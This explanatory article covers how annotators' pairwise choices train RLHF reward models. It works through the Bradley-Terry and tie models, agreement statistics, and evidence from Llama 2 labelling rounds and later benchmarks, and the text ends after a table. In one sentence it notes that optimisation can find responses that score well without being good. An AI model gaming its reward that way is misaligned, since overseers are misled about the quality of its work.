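# Ties and annotator disagreement when the compared model outputs are close in quality

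## How people's choices between two responses become a reward model

A language model writes text by predicting one word fragment at a time. A model trained only on internet text may continue a question with more such text instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, partly on people's choices of the better of two responses to the same request. Nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimise, but most people can tell which of two answers is better, and they find this far easier than writing a good answer themselves. Training on these choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) takes its standard recipe from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2022.

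The method becomes harder to use as the models improve, because both responses tend to be good, annotators (the people who choose between them) disagree more often, and more comparisons come out nearly even.

### From a prompt to a better model

Suppose the request, or prompt, is a question about getting red wine out of a cotton shirt. The model has already had a first round of fine-tuning on written examples, so it replies as an assistant would. It picks each next fragment of text at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. The annotator sees two of these answers, called a response pair, side by side.

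*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected comparisons for its chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses, and picked one according to written criteria for either helpfulness or safety. The responses came from two variants of the model, with varying randomness settings, so that they would differ. Other developers have shown more than two responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses at a time, to collect comparisons faster. Each ranking therefore contained between six and 36 pairs.

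Each choice is recorded as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The chosen response may still be wrong: if two answers about removing a wine stain from a shirt are both wrong, the annotator picks the one that would do less damage to the shirt.

People can read only a small share of what a model writes, so the developer next trains a second model, called the reward model, to imitate their choices. It usually starts as a copy of the language model, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a single number. Meta trained its reward models on more than 1.4 million of its own comparisons and on public datasets. Once trained, a reward model can score any response without comparing it to another.

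The language model then writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its original version. Without a restraint like this, training tends to find responses that score well but aren't good, because the reward model only approximates the judgments of the people whose choices it learned from. Meta also used a simpler procedure, sampling many responses to a prompt, keeping the one with the highest score, and fine-tuning the language model on it.

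Collection then starts again with responses from the improved model, because a reward model trained on the earlier responses is less accurate on the new ones. Meta collected its comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest version of the model before each further round of tuning. Commercial suppliers of preference data work on a similar schedule, and Lambert gives the example of a contract with weekly deliveries over six weeks. One such batch, collected on the models available at the time, is a labelling round.

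Both responses in a pair improve from round to round because they come from the newest model or closely related ones. In an early round, an annotator comparing answers about removing a stain may see one that recommends hot water, which sets the stain, and another that recommends cold water and salt. A few rounds later, both answers recommend cold water and salt, and they differ in whether the advice is a list.

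Many open datasets now use a strong language model rather than people to judge each pair, which is much cheaper. Lambert notes that the mix of human and machine judgements behind the leading models is not public.

### The formula behind the scores

To learn scores from picks, one needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly every reward model of this kind uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers one item to another equal to the first item's share of their combined strength. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, the probability that an annotator chooses response A over response B becomes

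$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, and a single score means little by itself.

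The training objective follows directly. The developer wants the scores under which the picks that annotators really made are most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of all those probabilities into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. For one pair, with $r_c$ the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ that of the rejected one, this gives the ranking loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

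When the reward model scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the reward model gave to the opposite pick, so a pair it already orders confidently and correctly has little effect on training, while a confident mistake has a large effect.

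The loss also handles disagreement sensibly. If 60 out of 100 annotators choose A and 40 choose B, the total loss over their choices is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ is 0.6, which makes A's score about 0.4 higher than B's. If they split evenly, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. With only one choice per pair, the reward model has to learn this balance from choices across similar pairs.

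The formula assumes that each response has one underlying strength and that annotators differ only by random scatter around it. It therefore treats two annotators with consistent but opposite tastes, one for short answers and one for thorough ones, the same as two annotators who choose almost at random. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the same chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It keeps the ranking loss but replaces each response's score with the log of a ratio, multiplied by a constant. The ratio is the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a frozen reference model.

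### Terms for close comparisons

The *quality gap* of a pair is how much better the average annotator finds one response than the other, measured on the scale of the reward model's scores. If 73 of every 100 annotators would pick the second wine-stain answer, the gap is about 1. If only 52 would, the gap is about 0.08. A pair with a small quality gap like this is a *near-tie*.

A *tie* is the label an annotator gives when she marks two answers "about the same". It can occur without a near-tie, which is a pair of answers close in quality, and a near-tie can occur without it. An annotator in a hurry may call a tie on a pair with a wide gap in quality, and a near-tie produces no tie labels if the screen has no button for them.

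A *forced choice* gives annotators no option to call a tie. Meta used one for Llama 2, so an annotator who saw no difference between the two answers still had to pick one. Rating scales can force a choice too. Lambert contrasts two scales. One has five points, running from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. The other, from Anthropic's early work, has eight points, and because that number is even, there is no middle point to choose.

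Meta's annotators also gave a *preference strength*, rating the chosen response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last label is close to a tie, but annotators who used it still had to choose a response. Most developers drop these ratings before training and keep only which response won.

*Reward model accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs (pairs not used in training) in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the annotator chose. Touvron and colleagues found that their helpfulness model was 63.2% accurate on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons. That looks poor next to the 50% a coin toss would get, but how poor it is depends on how often a second annotator would have agreed with the first.

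### Counting agreement, and correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. If two people label 100 pairs and their labels match on 70, the agreement rate is 70%. The agreement rate can also be calculated for ratings of single responses.

Some of those matches would occur even if neither person read anything. A *chance-corrected agreement* statistic subtracts them. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of such measures for language research, covers about a dozen, and many share one form:

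$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e},$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The measures differ mainly in how they work out $A_e$.

Cohen's kappa takes each annotator's own habits as the baseline. If one gives the label "good" to 30% of responses and the other to 30% as well, they will coincide on "good" by luck in 9% of cases, and summing over all labels gives $A_e$. Gwet's AC2 changes two things. It gives partial credit for near misses, so that "fair" against "good" counts for more than "poor" against "good". And it computes chance agreement from how widely the labels spread:

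$$A_e = \frac{T}{q(q-1)}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

$q$ is the number of labels, $p_k$ is the average share of label $k$ across the two annotators, and $T$ is the sum of the credits over all combinations of labels. On a three-point scale with the usual quadratic credits, an exact match gets 1, labels one step apart get 0.75, and labels two steps apart get 0. $T$ is then 6, and the fraction in front equals 1.

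The figures below are invented. Two annotators rate the same 100 responses as poor, fair or good, once in an early labelling round and once in a later one, after the model has improved. When they disagree, each is the stricter one half the time.

| | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "poor" | 25 | 0 |
| Both say "fair" | 30 | 2 |
| Both say "good" | 25 | 78 |
| One says "poor", the other "fair" | 10 | 0 |
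| One says "fair", the other "good" | 10 | 20 |
| **Agreement rate** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| **Kappa with quadratic credits** | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| **Gwet's AC2** | 0.85 | 0.94 |

In the early round, each annotator uses the three labels for 30, 40 and 30 responses. Chance agreement for kappa is $0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$, so kappa is $(0.80-0.34)/(1-0.34) = 0.70$. For AC2, the disagreements here get partial credit of 0.75, so observed agreement is $0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.75 = 0.95$. Chance agreement is $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.66$, so AC2 is $(0.95-0.66)/(1-0.66) = 0.85$.

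In the later round the annotators again agree on 80 of 100 responses, but each now labels 88 "good" and 12 "fair". Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 79% of the time, so 80% is barely better than chance, and kappa drops to 0.05. Partial credit does not help, as the third statistic shows. AC2 rises because its chance term shrinks to 0.21 when most labels fall in one category.

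When ratings crowd into one category, kappa can be low even though raters usually agree, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Raters in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but their kappa was 0.00. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one rater puts every item in the same category, however often the other agrees. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) had eight chemists rate exam questions from 1 to 5, and because the average was 4.53 they reported AC2 (0.913) instead of kappa. The choice of statistic can matter a good deal even when ratings are less crowded. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's relevance ratings with those of human raters and found a plain agreement rate of 0.56, a kappa of 0.35 and an AC2 with quadratic credits of 0.78.

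*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports the objection that replacing kappa with AC2 changes the question instead of correcting the answer. The later round in the table supports this objection. Each annotator marks 12 responses down to "fair", but they pick the same response only twice, when chance alone would have produced between one and two matches. The high AC2 reflects their agreement that the responses are good, while the low kappa reflects that they have almost no shared view of which ones fall short. That lack of a shared view is what matters when choosing between two good responses.

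When labels are ratings and the ratings have moved to the top of the scale, a fall in kappa from one labelling round to the next is weak evidence that annotators disagree more. Forced choices between two responses mostly avoid this problem. If the interface shuffles which response appears on the left, each side wins about half the time, so chance agreement stays near 0.5 and kappa is about twice the agreement rate minus one. Annotators who agree on 70% of pairs have a kappa of about 0.40, and those who agree on 60% have a kappa of about 0.20. A lower kappa then does mean that annotators agreed less often, as they tend to when the responses are closer in quality.

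## Why a smaller quality gap means less agreement and more ties

The Bradley-Terry formula fixes how often two annotators should agree at any given quality gap. Take a pair in which response A leads response B by a gap of $d$, so that each annotator picks A with probability $p = \sigma(d)$. Two annotators who judge the pair separately both pick A with probability $p \times p$, and both pick B with probability $(1-p) \times (1-p)$. Under a forced choice there is no other way to agree, so the agreement rate is

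$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the same quantity, rewritten as the 50% agreement expected from two people tossing coins plus an amount that depends on the square of the distance between $p$ and one half.

| Quality gap | Annotators who pick the better response | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
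| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

An agreement rate of 61% corresponds to a 73-27 split of opinion, not a 61-39 split. Halving the quality gap from 2 to 1 lowers agreement by 18 points, while halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it by only 2, because agreement is by then already almost at chance. To tell 53% from 51% with any confidence, a developer would need two labels on each of about 4,000 pairs in each labelling round. The agreement rate is therefore useful for noticing that pairs have become close, but it is a poor measure of how close they are.

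The gap can also be estimated from the agreement rate. If every pair in a batch had the same gap, 70% agreement would imply a gap of about 1.5, and 60% a gap of about 1. But real batches mix wide and narrow gaps. A batch in which half the pairs have a gap of 3 and the other half have no gap also gives about 70% agreement. A falling agreement rate can therefore mean that the gap has narrowed in all the pairs, or that a larger share of them have no gap.

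Annotators agree as often on two excellent answers as on two terrible ones if the quality gap is the same, so better models lower agreement only to the extent that their responses become closer in quality. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), a review of the statistics, notes that for the same reason two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

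### What happens when annotators can call a tie

Annotators sometimes pick the worse response because their impressions vary. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each look at a specimen, such as a sample of handwriting, produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value. The observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The closer the two typical values are, the more often the fluctuations reverse their order. Thurstone assumed the fluctuations follow a bell curve. With a logistic curve, which has a similar shape, the same account yields the Bradley-Terry formula. One can think of the *felt difference* on a given viewing as the quality gap plus a random amount, and the annotator picks A whenever the sum is above zero.

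Thurstone allowed no "equal" judgements. He assumed that an observer acts on any felt difference, however tiny, and conceded that this was probably not quite right for very small ones. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, relaxed the assumption: a judge declares a tie whenever the felt difference lies between $-t$ and $t$, for some threshold $t$. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper did the same on the logistic scale. If $\alpha$ is the threshold and $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, their model gives

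$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}} = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(d+\alpha) - \sigma(d-\alpha).$$

In this version, the annotator picks A only if it seems better than B by more than $\alpha$. When $\alpha = 0$, there are no ties and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

In 1970 R. R. Davidson reached a different formula from a different starting point. He wanted the ratio of A picks to B picks to stay at $e^{r_A}/e^{r_B}$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, whether or not annotators can also call a tie. This follows from an axiom about choice by R. Duncan Luce, which, as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, explain, Davidson's extension respects. He also wanted the tie probability to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product).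 Together these requirements give

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}.$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are. When two responses are equally good, annotators call $\nu$ ties for every time they choose a winner, so at $\nu = 1$ they call half the comparisons ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, this ratio is $(\theta - 1)/2$. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds training losses on both formulas and sets the parameters so that equally good responses tie half the time.

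The table below uses a lower tie rate. Its Rao-Kupper threshold of 0.5 and $\nu$ of 0.32 make the two models match at a gap of zero. The last column shows how often two annotators agree under the Rao-Kupper model when each can pick A, pick B or call a tie.

| Quality gap | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson | Agreement rate, forced choice | Agreement rate, tie allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
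| 2 | 11% | 17% | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 24% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 24% | 24% | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Ties become more common as the gap closes under both models, but most of the rise happens while the gap is still above 1. At a gap of zero, three in four annotators still prefer one answer. The threshold of 0.5 is small compared with the random part of the difference they perceive, so annotators usually feel that one answer is better even when the average annotator would see no difference.

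The tie option also lowers the agreement rate at every quality gap, because a third label gives two annotators more ways to disagree. A developer who adds a tie button between two labelling rounds can expect agreement to drop even if the responses haven't changed.

The two models differ most on pairs with a clear winner. At a gap of 3, Davidson's model gives more than twice as many ties as Rao and Kupper's, and the ratio grows as the gap widens. They also differ in how discarding ties affects the scores. At a gap of 1, the Rao-Kupper model gives 62% picks for A, 18% for B and 20% ties. Without the ties, A's share is 77%, from which a Bradley-Terry reward model would estimate a gap of about 1.2. Davidson's model gives 57% for A, 21% for B and 22% ties, and A's share without the ties is 73%, which matches the gap of 1, so discarding them does no harm to the scores. Which model fits better depends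 on how the annotators use the tie button, and a developer can check by counting ties on pairs with an obvious winner.

Cattelan reproduces a survey that shows the general pattern outside language models. In it, 303 economics students in Vienna compared pairs of six European universities as places to spend a semester, and could answer "no preference". London was the clear favourite. Students answered "no preference" 7% of the time in the five pairs that included London and 13% of the time in the other ten.

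In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots with similar ratings drew hardly more often than chatbots with very different ones, which seems at first to contradict the link between small quality gaps and ties. They used 106,000 comparisons from a public site where users put a question to two anonymous models and then pick a winner or declare a draw. Draws were slightly rarer, by 4% to 11%, only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest rating differences. The type of question mattered more. In a sample of 3,000, draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions that GPT-4.1 had rated easiest, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones.

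This finding is weaker evidence against the tie formulas than it seems, because a rating averages a model's performance over all kinds of questions, while $d$ belongs to one pair of responses. For example, a strong and a weak model will both name the capital of Peru correctly, and two equally rated models can write very different poems for the same request. But the finding does mean that one can't use the models' ratings to estimate how many near-ties a batch of their responses will contain.

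### Annotators who are unsure, and annotators who are sure but differ

In Thurstone's model, one person's impressions fluctuate, so that person might answer differently on another day. The same 73-27 split can also come from 100 people whose answers never change, 73 of whom prefer A and 27 B.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula from the second picture alone. Each annotator has a fixed personal bias towards each response and always picks the one they score higher. The only randomness comes from which annotator the developer draws from the population. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution across annotators, the share who pick A is exactly $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. They point out that the same model results if the scores are fixed and the comparison is random. The two versions predict the same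 data when each pair has only one label.

Writing the felt difference in three parts separates the two cases. For annotator $s$ on one particular viewing, it is

$$d + u_s + e,$$

where $d$ is the gap common to everyone, $u_s$ is annotator $s$'s lasting personal taste for A over B, which averages zero across annotators, and $e$ is a fresh random amount on each viewing. Cattelan describes models of this kind, in which each person's value for an item is a shared worth plus a personal term. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a similar split for labelling in general, and add a term for an annotator's overall habits, such as being a harsh marker. In a comparison harshness largely cancels out, because it falls on both responses.

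Suppose the average gap is zero in two teams of annotators. In the first, nobody has a personal preference, so every choice is random. In the second, half the annotators prefer the brief answer about the wine stain and half prefer the thorough one, each with a personal gap of 3. In both teams, the random part $e$ is logistic and the tie threshold is again 0.5.

| | Everyone unsure | Two camps, each sure |
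|---|---|---|
| Share who pick the brief answer | 50% | 50% |
| Two different annotators agree | 50% | 50% |
| The same annotator repeats her choice | 50% | 91% |
| Ties, if allowed | 24% | 5% |

The agreement rate between people is 50% in both teams, so it can't distinguish them. Test-retest agreement can. Let $p_s$ be the probability that annotator $s$ picks A. She repeats herself with probability $p_s^2 + (1-p_s)^2$, while two different annotators agree according to the average of $p_s$ over the whole team. Subtracting one from the other leaves

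$$\text{test-retest agreement} - \text{agreement between people} = 2 \times \text{variance of } p_s \text{ across annotators}.$$

When annotators agree with one another as often as they agree with their own earlier judgments, they don't differ in their leanings on the pair, and all the disagreement comes from uncertainty. If they agree with themselves more often, the excess reflects lasting differences between people. For example, if a team agrees with one another on 60% of pairs and with themselves on 75%, the variance of their personal probabilities of preferring a given response averages 0.075. Those probabilities typically lie about 27 percentage points from the team's average, a large spread. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge response pairs again after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons.

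Test-retest agreement can mistake uncertainty for taste, because an annotator who remembers her first answer may repeat it to be consistent. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that repeating the task takes time and money and that tired or bored annotators grow careless. That carelessness could make taste look like uncertainty. A steady habit, such as picking whichever answer has more bullet points, also produces high agreement without reflecting what the annotator would want if she thought about it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels come from people with only a weak preference, formed during the task, and others from people with none. If those people choose at random, their labels belong with the unsure ones, but if the page layout steers them the same way each time, they look sure.

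Tie labels give a weaker clue, because an even split with few ties suggests opposed tastes but can also mean that the annotators seldom use the tie button. In the Vienna survey, 144 students preferred St. Gallen to Barcelona, 134 preferred Barcelona, and 25 had no preference. Between Milan and Barcelona, 104 preferred Milan, 132 preferred Barcelona, and 67 had no preference. A threshold model fitted to the whole survey estimates a small gap for both pairs and predicts about 12% ties in each, but the actual shares were 8% and 22%. One plausible reason is that St. Gallen and Barcelona appeal to different students, while Milan and Barcelona appeal to many of the same ones. Knowing Spanish did raise a student's preference for Barcelona by about five times the tie threshold. But each student answered each question only once, so the survey can't rule out other explanations.

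When annotators are uncertain, asking more people helps because their random errors average out and even a small quality gap common to all of them eventually shows. When their tastes are opposed, asking more people only measures the split more precisely. A standard reward model then gives the brief and the thorough answer the same score, which suits neither group. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats the annotator's identity as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the labels but is not given to the reward model. It proves that, with such hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how often it would beat the alternatives, averaged over everyone. This average largely leaves out how strongly each person feels.

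### What the formulas assume

The numbers above depend on responses lying on a single scale of quality. If 73% of annotators prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the formula implies that 88% prefer A to C. Real choices can break this rule when responses differ in several ways. Annotators might prefer A to B because it is shorter, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it has a friendlier tone. Cattelan notes that choices can be systematically circular in this way, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern.

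The formulas also use the same amount of randomness for every pair, whereas Thurstone's full law let an ambiguous specimen produce more varied impressions than a clear one. If the random part of the felt difference doubles, a gap of 2 behaves like a gap of 1, and agreement falls from 79% to 61% although the typical impressions are as far apart as before. If later labelling rounds use harder questions, agreement can fall because the answers are harder to judge, even if they are no closer in quality. Reward model scores can't distinguish harder judging from a smaller quality gap, because they measure every gap relative to the randomness in people's choices.

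Independence means that the annotators don't confer and that the developer draws them from the same population. Two annotators from the same camp in the wine-stain example would agree 91% of the time, and a developer who measured agreement only within that camp would conclude that the pair had a clear winner. Thurstone saw a similar problem when he extended his law from one observer to a group, which he thought was safe as long as the group was "not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens.

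The tie models also assume that every annotator has the same threshold for calling a tie. Cattelan describes studies in which people used only part of a preference scale, and models that therefore give each person a different threshold. Without such models, a change in the tie rate may mean only that the developer has hired annotators who choose ties more readily.

Finally, annotators have to take equal care at every gap. If each annotator guesses at random on a fifth of pairs, agreement at a gap of 2 falls from 79% to 69%. Guessing on near-ties hardly changes agreement, which is already close to 50%, but extra care can change it a lot. Suppose two answers about the wine stain read equally well, but one recommends a product that damages cotton. An annotator who skims them sees a near-tie, while one who looks up the product sees a wide gap. The quality gap therefore depends partly on how long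 the annotators spend on each pair.

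## What labelling rounds and model comparisons show

If better models write responses that are closer in quality, annotators should mark more pairs as close in each new labelling round. Meta's annotation records from training Llama 2 show this trend. But other things changed over the same weeks, so this evidence needs support from studies that set or measure the quality gap directly.

### Fourteen weeks of comparisons at Meta

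Touvron and colleagues collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators had to choose one output, so the closest thing to a tie in the data is the weakest of the four preference strengths, "negligibly better / unsure".

The share of pairs with that label rose "dramatically" over the batches, while the share labelled "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the use of better versions of the chat model in each new batch, which left annotators struggling to choose between two equally good answers. They also report that annotators agreed more often on clearly different responses than on similar ones, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

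| Batch | Comparisons | Average turns per dialogue | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 259 |

The batches also grew about 45-fold, and the last three contain 45% of all the comparisons. A reward model trained on all of them therefore gets much of its data from the weeks when annotators were least sure of their choices. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice on only 55% of held-out pairs with the weakest label.

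In the safety comparisons, annotators marked both responses safe in 47% of pairs and both unsafe in 35%. Only 18% of pairs had one safe and one unsafe response. In the other 82%, annotators had to choose based on something finer than whether a response was safe.

### Other explanations for the trend

Over the same weeks, Meta asked annotators to move from fairly simple prompts to more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. A reward model's scores for the answers fell from batch to batch, which Touvron and colleagues take as a sign that the later prompts were harder.

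Harder prompts could make clear preferences more or less common. Suppose an annotator asks how two medicines interact, and one of the two answers is dangerously wrong. The quality gap is wide, and a pharmacist would mark the correct answer "significantly better". An annotator with no medical training may see two confident, well-written paragraphs and mark "negligibly better / unsure". Annotators use that label both when two answers are about equal and when they can't tell which is better, so it can become more common just because the prompts are harder to check.

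Meta also took on more annotators over time, and Touvron and colleagues say that the annotators worked faster as they became familiar with the task. New annotators may use the weakest label more freely than the original team did, and experienced ones may learn to choose "unsure" to finish difficult pairs quickly. The answers also grew 63% longer, which gave annotators more text to compare. Longer dialogues are a less likely cause. Touvron and colleagues say they collected more multi-turn dialogues to make the data more complex, but the average number of turns fell from 4.4 in the first batch to 3.6 in the eighth before rising to 4.3.

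Meta also used both the new version of its model and the previous one to write responses for the next batch, to check that the new version had not become worse. The quality gap therefore depends partly on how much each version improved on the last. If the early versions improved a lot and the later ones only a little, the gap would narrow even if all the answers were still mediocre.

A developer can tell these explanations apart by adding some old pairs to every batch. The responses in those pairs stay the same, so if annotators mark the pairs "unsure" more often in week 14 than in week 2, the annotators have changed. The developer could also have each new version of the model answer a fixed set of prompts, which would show whether the responses are getting closer in quality. In Meta's rounds, the models, prompts, annotators and response lengths all changed together, so the trend is consistent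 with better models but doesn't prove that they caused it.

### Agreement when two models are evenly matched

Meta also compared its finished models with competitors, and this evaluation did allow ties. Touvron and colleagues gathered more than 4,000 prompts and showed raters two responses to each, one from Llama 2 and one from another model, in random order. Three raters judged each pair on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

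The largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Agreement among the raters, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the models compared. It was near the bottom of that range when the two models had similar win rates, as Llama 2 and ChatGPT did. It was near the top when one model was clearly better, as when the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 won more than 75% of its comparisons with Falcon, an open model of similar size.

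This is what one would expect if close responses cause disagreement, but part of the difference may come from the statistic, because AC2 subtracts less for chance when most labels fall on one side. Suppose there are only two labels and raters agree on 70% of pairs. If each model wins half the time, the chance agreement is 50% and the statistic is 0.40. If one model wins 80% of the time, the chance agreement drops to 32% and the statistic rises to 0.56, with raters still agreeing on 70% of pairs. Those two values are almost the same as the ends of Meta's range. A lopsided win rate would have this effect if Meta computed AC2 on ratings sorted by model, but not if it used the ratings as they appeared on screen, where each model was equally likely to be A or B.

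Meta's prompts also affected how evenly matched the models seemed. Meta had put its own system prompt (standing instructions) before each ChatGPT request. When it removed the system prompt and reran the evaluation, Llama 2's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts.

### Studies that set the quality gap in advance

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the quality of the responses, whereas the true quality gaps in Meta's data are unknown. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or drafting a closing checklist, at three levels they called excellent, good and intermediate. A system prompt set the level by asking for more or less analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. Lawyers then made 1,530 forced choices between answers from different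 levels.

The lawyers picked the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they favoured the same level in 55.3% of cases. The formula for two independent annotators predicts almost exactly this, because

$$0.669^2 + 0.331^2 = 0.557.$$

The match supports the formula, but two lawyers almost never saw the same two texts, because Claude had written 50 versions of each answer. The 55.3% therefore measures how often they agreed about which level was better, not how often they would have agreed on a particular pair.

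As expected, the lawyers preferred the better answer more often when the gap in quality was larger. In 300 comparisons that they later revisited, they had originally preferred the excellent answer 74.4% of the time over an intermediate one and 64.2% of the time over a good one. In the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to gaps of about 1.07 and 0.58, which imply agreement rates of 62% and 54%. The ten-point difference in preference comes from only 12 lawyers, though, and may be partly due to chance.

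The lawyers' choices were much more reliable combined than individually. Yang and colleagues combined all the choices for each task, between 11 and 23 per pair of levels, and checked whether the result put the levels in the intended order. Excellent ranked above intermediate in 29 of the 30 tasks, good above intermediate in 28, and excellent above good in 25. A 67-33 split can therefore reflect a real difference, which a developer who collects only one label per pair will get backwards about a third of the time.

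The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-quality answer in each of the 300 comparisons to be longer than the other, and asked the same lawyers to choose again. The lawyers chose the higher-quality answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length, and the higher-quality answers would win only 57% of comparisons between answers of equal length. That would be a gap of about 0.3 instead of 0.9. But longer legal answers can contain more useful analysis, so this doesn't show that the lawyers were swayed by length alone.

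The gap also depended on who was judging. Lawyers with seven years of experience or less picked the higher level about 74% of the time, while those with twenty years or more picked it 56% of the time, not far from chance. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, who may have seen smaller differences between the answers or read them less closely. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, which is short for two pieces of legal work, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some lawyers may have relied on shortcuts such as length.

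Yang and colleagues had tried other ways of producing the levels. With some, such as using models of different sizes, a language model judge picked the better answer up to 90% of the time. They chose a method that gave about 68% because they didn't want the comparisons to be too easy. The 66.9% therefore reflects the quality gap they chose, not how close current models' responses usually are.

### Agreement as the measured gap grows

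Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReFigBench*, asked AI coding agents to rebuild 1,000 figures from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides. They tested ten combinations of model, software tools and workflow, using four models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 then scored every slide out of 100 against a fixed rubric, which gave a measure of the quality gap between slides. Human annotators saw the original figure beside two anonymous reconstructions and chose A, B or a tie. They gave 2,990 preferences other than ties, and Fan and colleagues checked how often the preferred slide had the higher score.

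| Difference between the two scores | Clear preferences | Match with one scoring run | Match with the average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 610 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 points | 816 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 points or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 90.9% |

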